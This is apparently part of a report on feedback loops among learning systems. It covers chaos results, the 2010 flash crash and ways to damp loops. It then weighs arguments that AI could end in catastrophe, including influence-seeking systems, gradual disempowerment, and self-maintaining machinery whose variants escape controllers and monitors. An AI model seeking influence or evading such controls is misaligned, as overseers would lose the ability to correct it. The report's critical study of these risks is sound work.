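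The proof of chaos assumes two features that are at most weakly related and not perfectly balanced. It also assumes that all predictors start from the same model, use the same learning rate and have access to the exact average error. The result is Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. Those starting points may be rare, so a loop can be chaotic in this sense even though most paths end in an ordinary cycle.

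Piliouras and Yu's theorem is about the predictors' total influence, although they describe the result as a limit on the number of agents. One predictor with enough influence is sufficient for chaos. If 100 small funds replace ten large ones and control the same capital, L stays the same and the loop is no less stable. Adding predictors can destabilise the loop only if they bring new influence.

Letting learners adjust their own learning rates does not always make the loop stable. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) shows this mathematically for a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more of them use it. The drivers learn fast while the two roads look equally good on past averages, and more slowly when one road looks better. The loop is still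 Li–Yorke chaotic if the learning rate never falls below a certain level and the balanced split between the roads is not exactly half and half.

The adaptive rule can make matters worse. Over time the averages for the two roads converge, so the learning rate approaches the value drivers use for equally good roads, which is the highest under this rule. As with the MH-96, a sensible rule for adjusting the gain (here, the learning rate) raises it. The theorem does not cover rules under which the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

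In the long run, the average share of drivers on each road does approach the balanced share, much as a random mixture of models can be stable even though the models keep changing. But the total delay can be much higher than if the shares stayed balanced. Suppose 100 drivers have two identical roads, and each driver's delay in minutes equals the number of cars on the road. If 50 take each road every day, the total delay is 5,000 minutes a day. If all 100 take one road today and the other tomorrow, each road still carries 50 cars a day on average, but the total delay is 10,000 minutes a day.

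### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Galla and Farmer point out that payoffs in their chaotic games alternate between bursts of change and calm periods, as prices do in financial markets. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many other processes also produce bursts. The best-documented runaway among automated traders happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

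Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, described the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds. These firms soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. All this trading counted as volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

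If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the loop's feedback strength is 0.09m, and the selling speeds up without limit when m is above about 11. On a calm day most buyers keep what they buy, so m is small and the rule is harmless. The same rule can become unstable when traders pass contracts to one another many times, which raises m.

The exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent.

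In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This fits the idea of emergent behaviour well, because much the same programs had run on the previous days without a crash, and the difference was in what they were connected to.

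The crash is weaker evidence about learning, because most of the programs followed fixed rules and the selling program did not learn that its own sales were raising the volume. It shows that automated systems can form an unstable loop within minutes, but it does not test the theorems about learners that adapt to each other.

### Ways to damp a loop

The simplest form of damping is to update more slowly. If each of the six forecasters in the example moves only halfway from its old forecast to the latest outcome, the multiplier changes from −1.2 to −0.1, and the loop settles almost at once. In general, if they move a fraction s of the way and their total influence is L, the multiplier is 1 − s(1 + L), so s must be below 2/(1 + L) for the loop to settle. Each new forecaster with influence increases L, which lowers this limit for all the others.

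Slower updates do not stabilise a loop with strong positive feedback. If b is 1.2, moving a fraction s of the way gives a multiplier of 1 + 0.2s, which is above 1 for every positive s. The runaway still happens, but it takes longer, which may give someone time to notice it. Slow learners also follow real changes less closely. A firm in a competitive market may therefore lose money by being the only one to slow down, even if every firm would gain from a calmer market.

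Regularisation, such as the penalty in Hardt's video example, weakens both positive and negative feedback, but makes predictions systematically too small. Forgetting has a similar effect in games, with a similar drawback. Pangallo and colleagues found that players who forget quickly or hardly respond to their scores settle, but on nearly random play, which may be far from the game's equilibrium.

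Trading halts break the loop temporarily. A trigger such as a large fall in price can start a halt without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. But the damage has already begun by then, and a halt in one market leaves connected markets open, as in 2010, when shares kept falling after a halt elsewhere. A halt helps only if something changes before the loop restarts, such as new buyers arriving. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update.

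Diversity can help when it spreads out the learners' reactions. If a random third of a large group of forecasters update each day, rather than all of them, the group stays stable up to a total influence of 5 instead of 1. This protection disappears if some event makes everyone update at once, or if many firms use copies of the same model on the same schedule. Diversity of aims can instead keep learners from settling. Pangallo and colleagues' players failed to settle because the two wanted different outcomes, which made their best replies circular.

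### Signs that a loop is close to its threshold

A loop close to runaway growth recovers slowly from disturbances. If each round multiplies a deviation by b and adds random noise, the loop's behaviour changes as follows when b approaches 1.

| b | Rounds until a disturbance has halved | Correlation between one round and the next | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
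| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

An operator can measure all three quantities without understanding the system's internals, either by watching its normal fluctuations or by nudging it and timing the recovery, but accurate estimates need a lot of data. With 100 rounds and a true b of 0.9, the estimate could easily be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. A trading program may complete 100 rounds in seconds, but a model that developers retrain every month takes more than eight years, and b will probably have changed in the meantime. Variance can also rise because the outside world has become noisier.

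Overcorrection has different warning signs. In the loop with no delay, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. As k rises from 0 to 1, recovery gets faster, which looks like an improvement. Recovery slows only as k rises from 1 to 2, where successive deviations have opposite signs and the correlation between them falls towards −1 rather than rising towards 1. An operator who watched only for rising correlation would miss this. With a delay of d steps, the warning sign is an oscillation that fades slowly and repeats about every 4d + 2 steps.

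Some failures give no such warning. In the X-15 simulation, the control surface suddenly lost 80% of its effect, so the aircraft did not approach the threshold gradually. A loop may also recover well from small disturbances but not from large ones. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues found settings at which both a regular cycle and a chaotic motion are possible, and which one the drivers end up in depends on where they start. Small disturbances around the regular cycle would not reveal the chaotic motion.

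Operators may also cancel the safety benefit of an early warning by running the system closer to instability. The MH-96 had such a warning, since it checked continuously for the oscillations that precede instability. Its designers had it raise the gain when it detected none, so the X-15-3 routinely flew close to the threshold, with little room for a sudden change.

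## Arguments that feedback loops could end in catastrophe

Unstable loops have already disrupted share trading and may have contributed to the loss of an aircraft. Several researchers argue that larger loops, running through whole economies or populations of machines, could leave people without control over their future or kill everyone. Anyone arguing this has to explain why the feedback would be strong enough to do so and why nothing would damp it. Measurements would help, but nobody has any for most of these loops.

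### AI that speeds up AI research

In one feedback loop, AI systems help with AI research, which leads to better AI systems that help more. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to bring b further improvements of the same size. If b is 0.5, one improvement made by people leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 improvements in total, counting the original. If b is 0.8, the total is 5. Once b reaches 1, progress would continue even if people contributed nothing more.

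In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that this loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. In the model, this means b is below 1 and rising. The same increase in b has a larger effect when b is closer to 1. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10.

The work that AI does not speed up damps the loop. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half is unchanged, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. Experiments may be hard to speed up because they have to run on a limited number of chips, and discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. But an estimate of b holds only for the current division of work between people and machines. The loop's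 output changes that division, so b can rise while the loop runs, as the gain of the X-15's controller did.

A self-sustaining research loop would make the other arguments more pressing, because AI systems would change faster while the people correcting them worked at the same pace as before. The loop would not be a catastrophe in itself.

### Optimising what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from the premise that machine learning helps more with goals that people can measure than with goals they can't. Institutions therefore pursue stand-ins, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. A stand-in works well until it is optimised so strongly that manipulating the measure becomes an easier way to improve it than doing what people wanted. Because people also rely on such measures to judge how things are going, Christiano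 concludes that society could gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the problem while most indicators look good.

A bad measure creates runaway feedback only if it also weakens correction. Suppose that each year optimisation adds 1 to the gap between what the measures show and what people actually want, and people correct half of the gap that was there at the start of the year. The gap then settles at 2. Now suppose that a larger gap is harder to correct, so people correct only a share 0.5 − 0.05g of it, where g is the size of the gap. A gap that starts at zero still settles, but at about 2.8.

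If optimisation adds 1.3 a year to the gap instead of 1, there is no fixed point. Growth slows to 0.05 a year when the gap is near 5, so the gap looks almost settled, but then growth speeds up again. The gap takes about 50 years to grow from 2.8 to 10, at which point people can no longer correct anything. Returning to 1 a year helps only if the gap is still below about 7.2.

There is good evidence that measures can diverge from the goals they stand for, such as the chatbots that learned to please susceptible users. There is much less evidence that such divergence weakens people's ability to respond. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but that was easy because the flattery was obvious and the previous version was still available. Damping feedback loops in general requires checks that don't rely on the measure the loop may distort, such as crime surveys alongside police records,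 and the power to reverse a decision when the check and the measure differ.

Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. If many of them hold important positions, a war or other shock could set off a chain of failures that people can't stop. This scenario depends on training producing influence-seeking systems, which the argument from measurement does not establish.

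### Production that continues whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) focuses on the processes that systems take part in rather than on individual systems. He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it continues in much the same way no matter which people or machines carry it out. In his main story, companies automate their management because faster companies win business from slower ones. A company whose manager refuses to automate either replaces the manager or loses its customers. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or buyers. They then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

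The strength of the feedback in this story depends on how much business automated companies create for each other. Suppose every $1 of sales by these companies leads them to order $m of goods and services from other automated companies. Each $1 that people spend then supports 1/(1 − m) dollars of sales in total, which is $2 if m is 0.5 and $10 if m is 0.9. If m reaches 1, production can continue without human customers.

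Wages, taxes and dividends lower m because they pass money back to people. The scenario therefore requires companies to keep reinvesting nearly everything, or people to lose the ability to enforce their claims as owners and citizens. Owners whose software reliably did what they wanted could also have it warn them before their water ran out. Critch's best reply is that knowing about a danger may not be enough if each company loses by acting alone.

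Governments have sometimes solved this familiar problem with rules that bind every competitor at once. A limit on emissions changes what is profitable for all of them, whereas replacing one manager leaves the process unchanged. The success of such rules would depend on whether governments could still enforce them and would want to. Nobody has measured m for a fully automated sector, because none exists.

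### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can take over these roles, an important reason to serve people becomes weaker. Wealth can also buy political power, and political power can change the rules of the economy, so influence in one area carries over to others. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose influence through many small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power.

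An invented model shows why the connections matter. Suppose that a loss of influence in any of the three areas causes a further loss of w times its size in each of the other two. A one-point loss imposed on all three then grows to 1/(1 − 2w) points in each. This is 2.5 points if w is 0.3 and 5 points if w is 0.4, and from w = 0.5 the losses never stop growing. If only two areas were connected, the losses would grow without limit only from w = 1. Someone who studied only the economy and the state could therefore find a stable loop at w = 0.6 and miss that the three areas together are unstable.

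The connections can also allow the state to correct a loss in the economy. Workers who lose income may vote for parties that promise to replace it, and states support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections may depend on people having influence elsewhere. Pensioners, for example, vote and have relatives who work and pay taxes.

Parts of this are measurable, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. These figures show how much institutions depend on people's labour, but the argument also depends on how much worse institutions treat people when that dependence falls. Oil-funded states provide some evidence, since many of them give citizens little political power. But Norway also has a large oil income and remained a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be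 the whole explanation. Nobody has estimated w for the connections as a whole.

### Instability among many AI systems

The last two arguments concern slow changes, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also considers fast ones. It lists destabilising dynamics as one of seven risk factors when many AI systems interact, which also include selection pressures and network effects. The report is mainly a catalogue, so the following argument for catastrophe is a reconstruction from it. Many AI systems will act on one another. Such groups can amplify disturbances, cycle, become chaotic or change abruptly from one state to another. If they control something essential, such as weapons or electricity, they could cause a catastrophe before anyone can intervene.

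Whether anyone can intervene depends on how fast the loop runs. A disturbance that grows by half in each round becomes a million times as large after about 34 rounds. That takes about half a minute if each round lasts a second, and nearly three years if each lasts a month.

This argument has the best evidence for its mechanism, which is supported by the flash crash, the theorems on learning in games and many simulations. The evidence for its conclusion is much weaker, since the flash crash was soon over. Exchanges can halt trading, but a power grid may not have a safe state to pause in, and nobody can call back a missile the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. The danger of a fast loop depends on whether it is stable and on how much damage it can do before a halt takes effect.

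### Machinery that maintains itself

The most sweeping claim is that no design of a self-sufficient AI system could stay safe. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed this argument, and Remmelt Ellen presented it to AI safety researchers in *The Control Problem* (2023). They call it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material of the machinery. The theory applies to machines that can maintain and reproduce all their parts, along with the mines and factories this requires, without people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Will Petillo, 2024) sets it out in nine steps, summarised below.

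1. Self-sufficient machinery keeps learning and replacing its parts, so its components vary.
2. No system can foresee or detect everything that its components do to the world.
3. Variants whose effects help them to persist, grow or be copied become more common.
4. Holding back this selection for ever requires more control than any system can have.
5. Artificial components need conditions that are deadly to biological life, and they have a competitive advantage over it.

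According to the argument, such machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if its original goals were good. Petillo presents the argument as plausible without endorsing it.

In this argument, components would come, over many generations, to change their surroundings in whatever ways kept them running, without any component needing a plan. Ellen gives an example in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Making chips involves heating silicon compounds above 1,400 °C, while computation runs best at very low temperatures, and people can survive neither. The better-known argument differs in that it has an AI system planning to acquire resources because they help with almost any goal.

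Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reproduces in cats and makes infected rats approach them. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but cannot detect what is changing its behaviour. Ellen adds that harmful variants could help the machinery grow, rather than damage it as a parasite damages its host. Selection would then remove the safety controls as a burden.

### Whether rarer copying errors would help

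A small model shows what the fourth premise requires. Let r be the ratio of growth-seeking variants to ordinary components. Suppose that in each generation the variants multiply 1 + s times as fast, a controller removes a share d of them, and errors or learning add new ones at the rate u. Then

r(t+1) = u + (1 + s)(1 − d)·r(t).

This is the one-variable forecasting loop again, with b = (1 + s)(1 − d). The table takes s = 0.1.

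| Share removed per generation (d) | Rate of new variants (u) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | one in a million | variants settle at about 8 per million |
| 5% | one in a million | variants equal ordinary components after about 240 generations |
| 5% | one in a trillion | the same after about 560 generations |

Making new variants a million times rarer little more than doubles the wait. In this model, they take over unless the controller removes them faster than they multiply. At s = 0.1, it has to remove just over 9% of them per generation.

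A critic commenting on *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that errors could be so rare that none ever takes hold. An AI system could use checksums, which reveal altered data, and keep many copies of itself that inspect one another and shut down any that differ. Suppose seven copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in the same place. The chance that at least four are wrong is about 35 in 10²⁴. Even after 10¹⁸ such comparisons, the majority would probably never have been wrong. The formula above would not apply then, because there would be no variants to spread.

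Ellen replies that this works for bits but not for larger structures, such as a neural network's mistaken belief or the combined effect of many factories. A checksum compares data with a correct version, but a learning machine has no correct version of what it has yet to learn. All seven copies could also learn the same harmful thing. The reply makes a convincing case that exact copying would not be enough, but it does not show that a controller would fail to notice and remove harmful behaviour, the process that d represents in the model.

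### Whether a controller could hold back selection

Ellen acknowledges that every controller is incomplete and that the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Premise 2 therefore does not establish premise 4. In the model, a controller that misses 80% of the variants in each generation still keeps them rare.

A variant that the controller can't detect at all (d = 0) is a harder case. It grows by 10% per generation, and removing the other variants leaves it more room. Ellen argues that error correction thus selects for whatever escapes it. But a variant has to change the world a great deal to make it uninhabitable, and a controller could monitor those changes without inspecting every component. It could measure the air, limit how much land factories occupy and check whether people are getting ill.

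Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because people depend on countless subtler conditions that no controller could track. Monitoring people's health would cover many of these without anyone having to list them, but the response might still come too late if the damage takes decades to appear or can't be reversed. The dispute depends on how quickly harm becomes visible compared with how quickly it spreads, and nobody has numbers for either.

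In a discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, another critic points out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and avoiding the limits of what is possible. The critic argues that a more intelligent system should be better at this. A defender of the theory replies that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight despite the extra controls introduced after two fatal crashes. This example shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures accumulate into total catastrophe, and air travel as a whole remained very safe.

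The defender's more important point is that a machine that keeps learning keeps creating new unknowns, which affects whether failure is inevitable over a long enough time. If the risk of losing control stays at 0.01% a year, the chance of having lost it is 63% after 10,000 years and keeps rising towards 100%. If the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and halves every thousand years, the chance that control is ever lost is only about 13%. Premise 4 therefore needs a reason why the risk could not keep falling fast enough. The steady supply of unknowns would be such a reason if nobody could get better at handling them, but the theory still has to prove that.

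Ellen's essay leaves out the formal reasoning, and Petillo says that proving the fourth premise is beyond the scope of his post. A critic discussing *The Control Problem* concludes that Landry and Ellen describe a scenario that is plausible but not logically necessary. That seems the fairest reading of the published argument.

### How much selection there would be

Natural selection also needs inherited traits and differences in how often those traits are copied. Proponents argue that selection could continue even if one AI system controlled everything and had no competitors, because it could act on the system's parts, as it acts on cancer cells inside a body. This is possible in principle, but a body depends on cells that copy themselves, while a designer could make an AI system's parts unable to do so.

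Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands because evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. When people choose which systems to copy, the process resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves, and breeders can select for obedience.

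Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" selection in *Evolvable AI* (2026), but are more worried about a shift to ecosystem selection, in which open environments determine what survives. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, central human control. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, contrasts their paper with a reply by Boudry, who says in the reply's title that evolvable AI is "not yet a Darwinian threat".

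Human control of copying would damp the loop, though breeders do not always get what they intend, as when users' choices favour the more flattering chatbot. The substrate argument concerns machinery that has already escaped breeder selection, and it gives little basis for estimating how likely people are to let that happen.

Biological evolution usually takes many thousands of years to produce large changes, but Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, notes that code can spread between machines much faster than genes spread. Landry estimates that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction in under 500 years. Ellen supports this estimate by arguing that machines would evolve quickly, partly because variants could reuse existing code and factories could reproduce hardware in days to months. These arguments give reason to expect machines to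 evolve faster than organisms, but they don't establish 500 years or any other figure. If a generation took a month, the 240 generations in the table would last 20 years. If the controller removed 9% per generation instead of 5%, b would be 1.001 and the same takeover would require nearly 7,000 generations, or about 575 years.

### Whether a well-meaning system would stop

If the argument is correct, an AI system that cared about people could work this out too. Critics suggest that it could shut itself down before it became dangerous, move its factories to other planets or switch to materials compatible with life. Ellen replies that a population of components doesn't make decisions as a whole. Some parts might leave the Earth, but any that stayed would have more resources and would multiply. In Ellen's view, a system built from materials like those of living cells would no longer be the artificial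 machinery the theory is about.

The reply about leaving assumes that a central controller can no longer make all the parts obey, so it can't be used as evidence that control must fail. A system that shut down early would avoid the problem. A defender of the theory objects that an AI system that found lasting safety impossible might stop caring about it and pursue some other goal. That could happen, but it raises a doubt about whether the system was well-meaning in the first place, and the theory was supposed to hold even for a well-meaning system.

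People and machines might also come to depend on each other. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination, and harming people could harm the machines. Ellen objects that earlier mergers joined organic partners with similar needs, while self-sufficient machinery would by definition not need people. The objection holds for machinery that is already self-sufficient, but a lasting dependence on people could prevent machinery from reaching self-sufficiency.

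Self-sufficient machinery does not exist, so no one has measured s, d or u for it. Experiments with self-copying software in a closed test environment could estimate how quickly variants escape a controller, and whether better controllers fall behind as the software grows more complex. Steadily falling escape rates would count against the fourth premise, though the experiments would not settle what happens over centuries.

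## Whether inspecting the parts can predict the whole in principle

Ellen's case that no controller could hold back selection depends partly on the claim that nobody can learn enough from a machine's insides to know what it will do in the world over time. The question of prediction also arises for ordinary feedback loops, since developers and regulators usually examine AI systems one at a time. Component inspection means studying a system's weights, code and internal activity apart from the environment it will run in. For neural networks, its most ambitious form is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the network's computations.

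### One model in two environments

Suppose two towns install identical copies of a program that forecasts attendance at a weekly market, in thousands above or below normal. Each week the developer retrains each copy on its town's latest count, using squared error with no penalty, so the next forecast equals that count. People in the first town enjoy crowds, and people in the second avoid them. Attendance is 1 plus b times the forecast, where b is positive in the first town and negative in the second. Both copies start with a forecast of 0.

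| Town | b | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enjoy crowds | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.938 | settles at 2 |
| People avoid crowds | −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, 3.438 | swings ever more widely around 0.4 |

The two copies are identical at the start and still identical after the first retraining, so no inspection at that stage could tell which one would settle. The internals alone therefore can't determine what the loop will do. The model is a single number that anyone can read, so this limit doesn't come from complexity.

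From the second retraining on, the copies do differ. Each change in the forecast is b times the previous change, so someone who had kept three successive versions could calculate b (here −1.5 divided by 1). Inspecting a system that has already been learning in its environment can therefore reveal something about that environment, but only after the feedback has begun, and noise in real data would make the estimate less precise.

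The environment doesn't determine the outcome alone either. In the town that avoids crowds, several other learning rules would have settled.

| Learning rule | Values of b at which it settles | Result at b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest count | between −1 and 1 | swings widen |
| Fit the latest count with a penalty of δ = 1 | between −2 and 2 | settles at 0.29, which is too low |
| Move halfway to the latest count | between −3 and 1 | settles at 0.4 |
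| Average all past counts | any value below 1 | settles at 0.4 |

An inspector who knows the learning rule can therefore say which environments are safe for it, and someone else can measure b to see whether a particular town is one of them. For a retrained model, the inspector would have to look for the rule in the developer's training code and schedule, because the weights don't contain it. For an agent that adapts during a run, the weights determine how it responds to its context, and a tester can measure this by giving it chosen histories.

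*Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a system would learn while in use and do much of its thinking through its surroundings, so reasoning about it would require a model of those surroundings and how it learns.

### Park's argument from complexity

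In the market example, anyone who knows both the rule and the town can calculate what will happen. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that there would probably be no such calculation for AGI.

The central idea comes from an article on ecology by Beckage and colleagues. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be millions of years from now without calculating its position for all the years in between. A process with no such shortcut is computationally irreducible, and the only way to learn its outcome is to let it run. Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems are often computationally irreducible: nobody can list in advance which features of a species' surroundings will matter, the species affect one another in too many ways, and they create conditions that did not exist before. Park thinks all three are likely to hold for advanced AI agents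 and their environments.

A developer could then predict what an agent will do only by running it in an exact copy of its environment or by using a coarse model that leaves out most of the detail. Coarse models usually predict only the direction of a change. Fisher's principle is a rare exception. It correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters, but it covers only one of an animal's many traits. Park therefore prefers simple safety measures, such as limiting which actions an AGI can take and testing it in isolation, as high-security laboratories do with dangerous viruses.

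The argument makes irreducibility plausible but doesn't establish it. It relies heavily on a comparison with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project, and it never produced a working causal model. Park blames irreducibility for the failure. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience replied that bad management and inflated goals could explain it equally well, and that neural networks are far easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every weight exactly, know the learning rule and the training data, and can repeat an experiment on identical copies.

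Park accepts that these advantages are real but points out that developers still lack knowledge of the environment in which the system will be used. For example, they can't test a system in a world where someone has broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, because nobody can yet break it. This is a good reply, but it repeats the argument from the two towns, and it would hold even if every part of the system had a shortcut.

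### Ellen's argument from effects in the world

Interpretability studies how a network turns inputs into outputs. Remmelt Ellen's *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety* (2022) begins by arguing that this leaves out the danger, which lies in what the outputs do afterwards, including how people and machines respond to them and what comes back as new input. In Ellen's view, computation is a tiny subset of the interactions between a system's parts and their surroundings.

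Ellen lists fourteen reasons why inspection falls short, which fall into roughly four groups.

Inspecting the parts can leave their function ambiguous. Different circuits in a network can behave alike on all the inputs that inspectors try, and one circuit can do different jobs on different inputs. Feedback makes this worse, because a system can push its own inputs beyond the range that inspectors tested. Suppose one program always returns its input unchanged, and another does the same up to 10 but returns 0 above that. If each starts with an input of 0, and each later input is 1 plus 1.5 times the last output, the programs behave identically until the input passes 10 on the fifth round.

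Other reasons concern monitoring. A program that checks another program's effects has to be larger than the one it checks, can look for only some kinds of error, and responds late.

Prediction also has physical limits, because sensors have limited precision and chaotic processes amplify whatever the sensors miss. The last group of limits concerns selection by the environment, which leads to substrate-needs convergence. A component's code does not record which of its past effects on the world caused it to persist, so inspecting the code cannot reveal this history.

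Many of these reasons apply to any program with inputs and outputs. A payroll program also runs on imperfect hardware, and reading its code does not show what employees will do with their wages, but an accountant can still check that it pays the right amounts. The reasons about ambiguity and selection are stronger, because a learning system's behaviour may change after inspection in ways that a payroll program's does not.

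Ellen also holds that watching a system from outside would not be enough, and quotes an argument by Forrest Landry. Any feedback control needs to sense what is happening, model the system, predict what it will do, compare this with a standard, send a signal and have the power to act. According to Landry, none of the six can be complete enough to make AGI safe. A thermostat works with very little of each, since it measures one temperature and doesn't forecast the weather. Controlling an AGI would surely take much more, but Ellen's account of the argument doesn't include a calculation of how much.

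The position also contains a tension, because Ellen thinks that nobody could simulate an ecosystem of machines in detail but that some of its long-run outcomes can still be predicted, as Landry does in forecasting extinction. If that is right, some predictions about the whole are possible even when the details are unpredictable. Reassuring predictions may not be as easy to justify as alarming ones, but each needs its own argument.

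### Chaos, undecidability and irreducibility

People who argue about the limits of prediction often run together three different ideas.

| Limit | What it rules out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | predicting the exact path far ahead from imperfect measurements | averages, ranges and short-term forecasts |
| Undecidability | one method that answers a question about unlimited time for every system | answers for particular systems, or for a fixed length of time |
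| Irreducibility | finding the exact outcome faster than by running the process | running a faster copy, bounds and coarse facts |

The rule x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), the report's opening example of chaos, shows how much can remain predictable in a chaotic system. Small errors roughly double at each step on average, so predicting x 100 steps ahead would require knowing its starting value to about 30 decimal places. But for almost every starting value, the long-run average of x is 0.5, and x is above 0.999 about 2% of the time. If values above 0.999 were dangerous, an operator would know how often to expect them without knowing when.

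This rule also has a shortcut. If θ is the angle for which sin²θ equals x(0), then

x(t) = sin²(2^t·θ).

The rule is chaotic but not irreducible, because with a precise enough starting value one can calculate step 1,000 without calculating the 999 steps before it. Moore (1990) makes the same point in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* about another standard example of chaos, which amounts to shifting a string of digits one place at each step. One can find the digit that will arrive after 1,000 steps by looking 1,000 places along the string.

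Moore then describes systems with a stronger kind of unpredictability. A single particle bouncing among a finite number of curved mirrors can carry out any computation, with the endless digits of its position serving as memory. Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then the same question as whether a program will ever stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, making the prediction wrong. As a result, no general method can answer most questions about the long-term behaviour of Moore's systems, even when the starting position is known exactly. Unlike in ordinary chaotic systems, even long-run averages can't always be computed.

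This result constrains real learning systems less than it may seem to, because it assumes unlimited time and unlimited memory or precision. One can always find out whether a program will do something within 10,000 steps by running it for that long. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that real objects have a finite number of molecules, so one could in principle list every configuration they can take. It quotes David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, as saying that such results are profound but have no implications for humans. Moore disagrees, and other physicists point out that theories with infinities are often the only workable description of a finite world, as when climate scientists treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

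Knowing that a system is finite does little by itself to help predict it in practice. A deterministic system with 300 bits of memory and no outside input must start repeating itself within 2^300 steps, but that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Questions about such a system are decidable, but nobody could answer them by listing every possible state.

More important for safety, undecidability rules out only a method that works for every system. Physicists can still calculate the properties of copper, and developers can still prove something about one program. Ellen uses a related result, Rice's theorem, to argue that no shortcut could assess the code that a self-modifying AGI adds to itself. The theorem does mean that any checker that is never wrong must sometimes return "don't know", but a developer could block every change the checker doesn't approve.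 This would be logically sound, but for large neural networks the checker might approve almost nothing, and the method works only if the AGI can't get around the block.

Moore admits that the systems in the paper are somewhat contrived, but thinks it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity are about as complex. According to a lecture on Complexity Explorer, a website for courses on complex systems, it is an open question whether chaotic systems found in nature are undecidable.

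Irreducibility is more relevant to AI agents, because it can affect a finite system over a finite time. It means that no calculation can predict the outcome in fewer steps than the system itself takes, but a faster computer can still run those steps sooner. An agent can complete a simulated year of business in much less than a year, so developers can sometimes see the outcome in advance even when no formula would give it. They can't do this when the environment includes millions of people, because nobody can copy those people and run them at high speed. Developers can run a trial with real users instead, but the trial is already part of what they wanted to predict.

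Irreducible behaviour can still have limits. Suppose an agent trades in such a complicated way that no shortcut can predict its profits. If its account holds $500 and the bank does not allow it to borrow, it can't lose more than $500. Averages can also be predictable. Beckage and colleagues give the example of a forest, where it may be impossible to predict which tree will fill a particular gap, but the overall mix of species stays roughly predictable. They add that most ecosystems have too few parts, and too many local interactions, for averaging to work as well as it does for the molecules of a gas. A market with three pricing agents also has too few parts for averaging to work that well.

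### What a safety check has to predict

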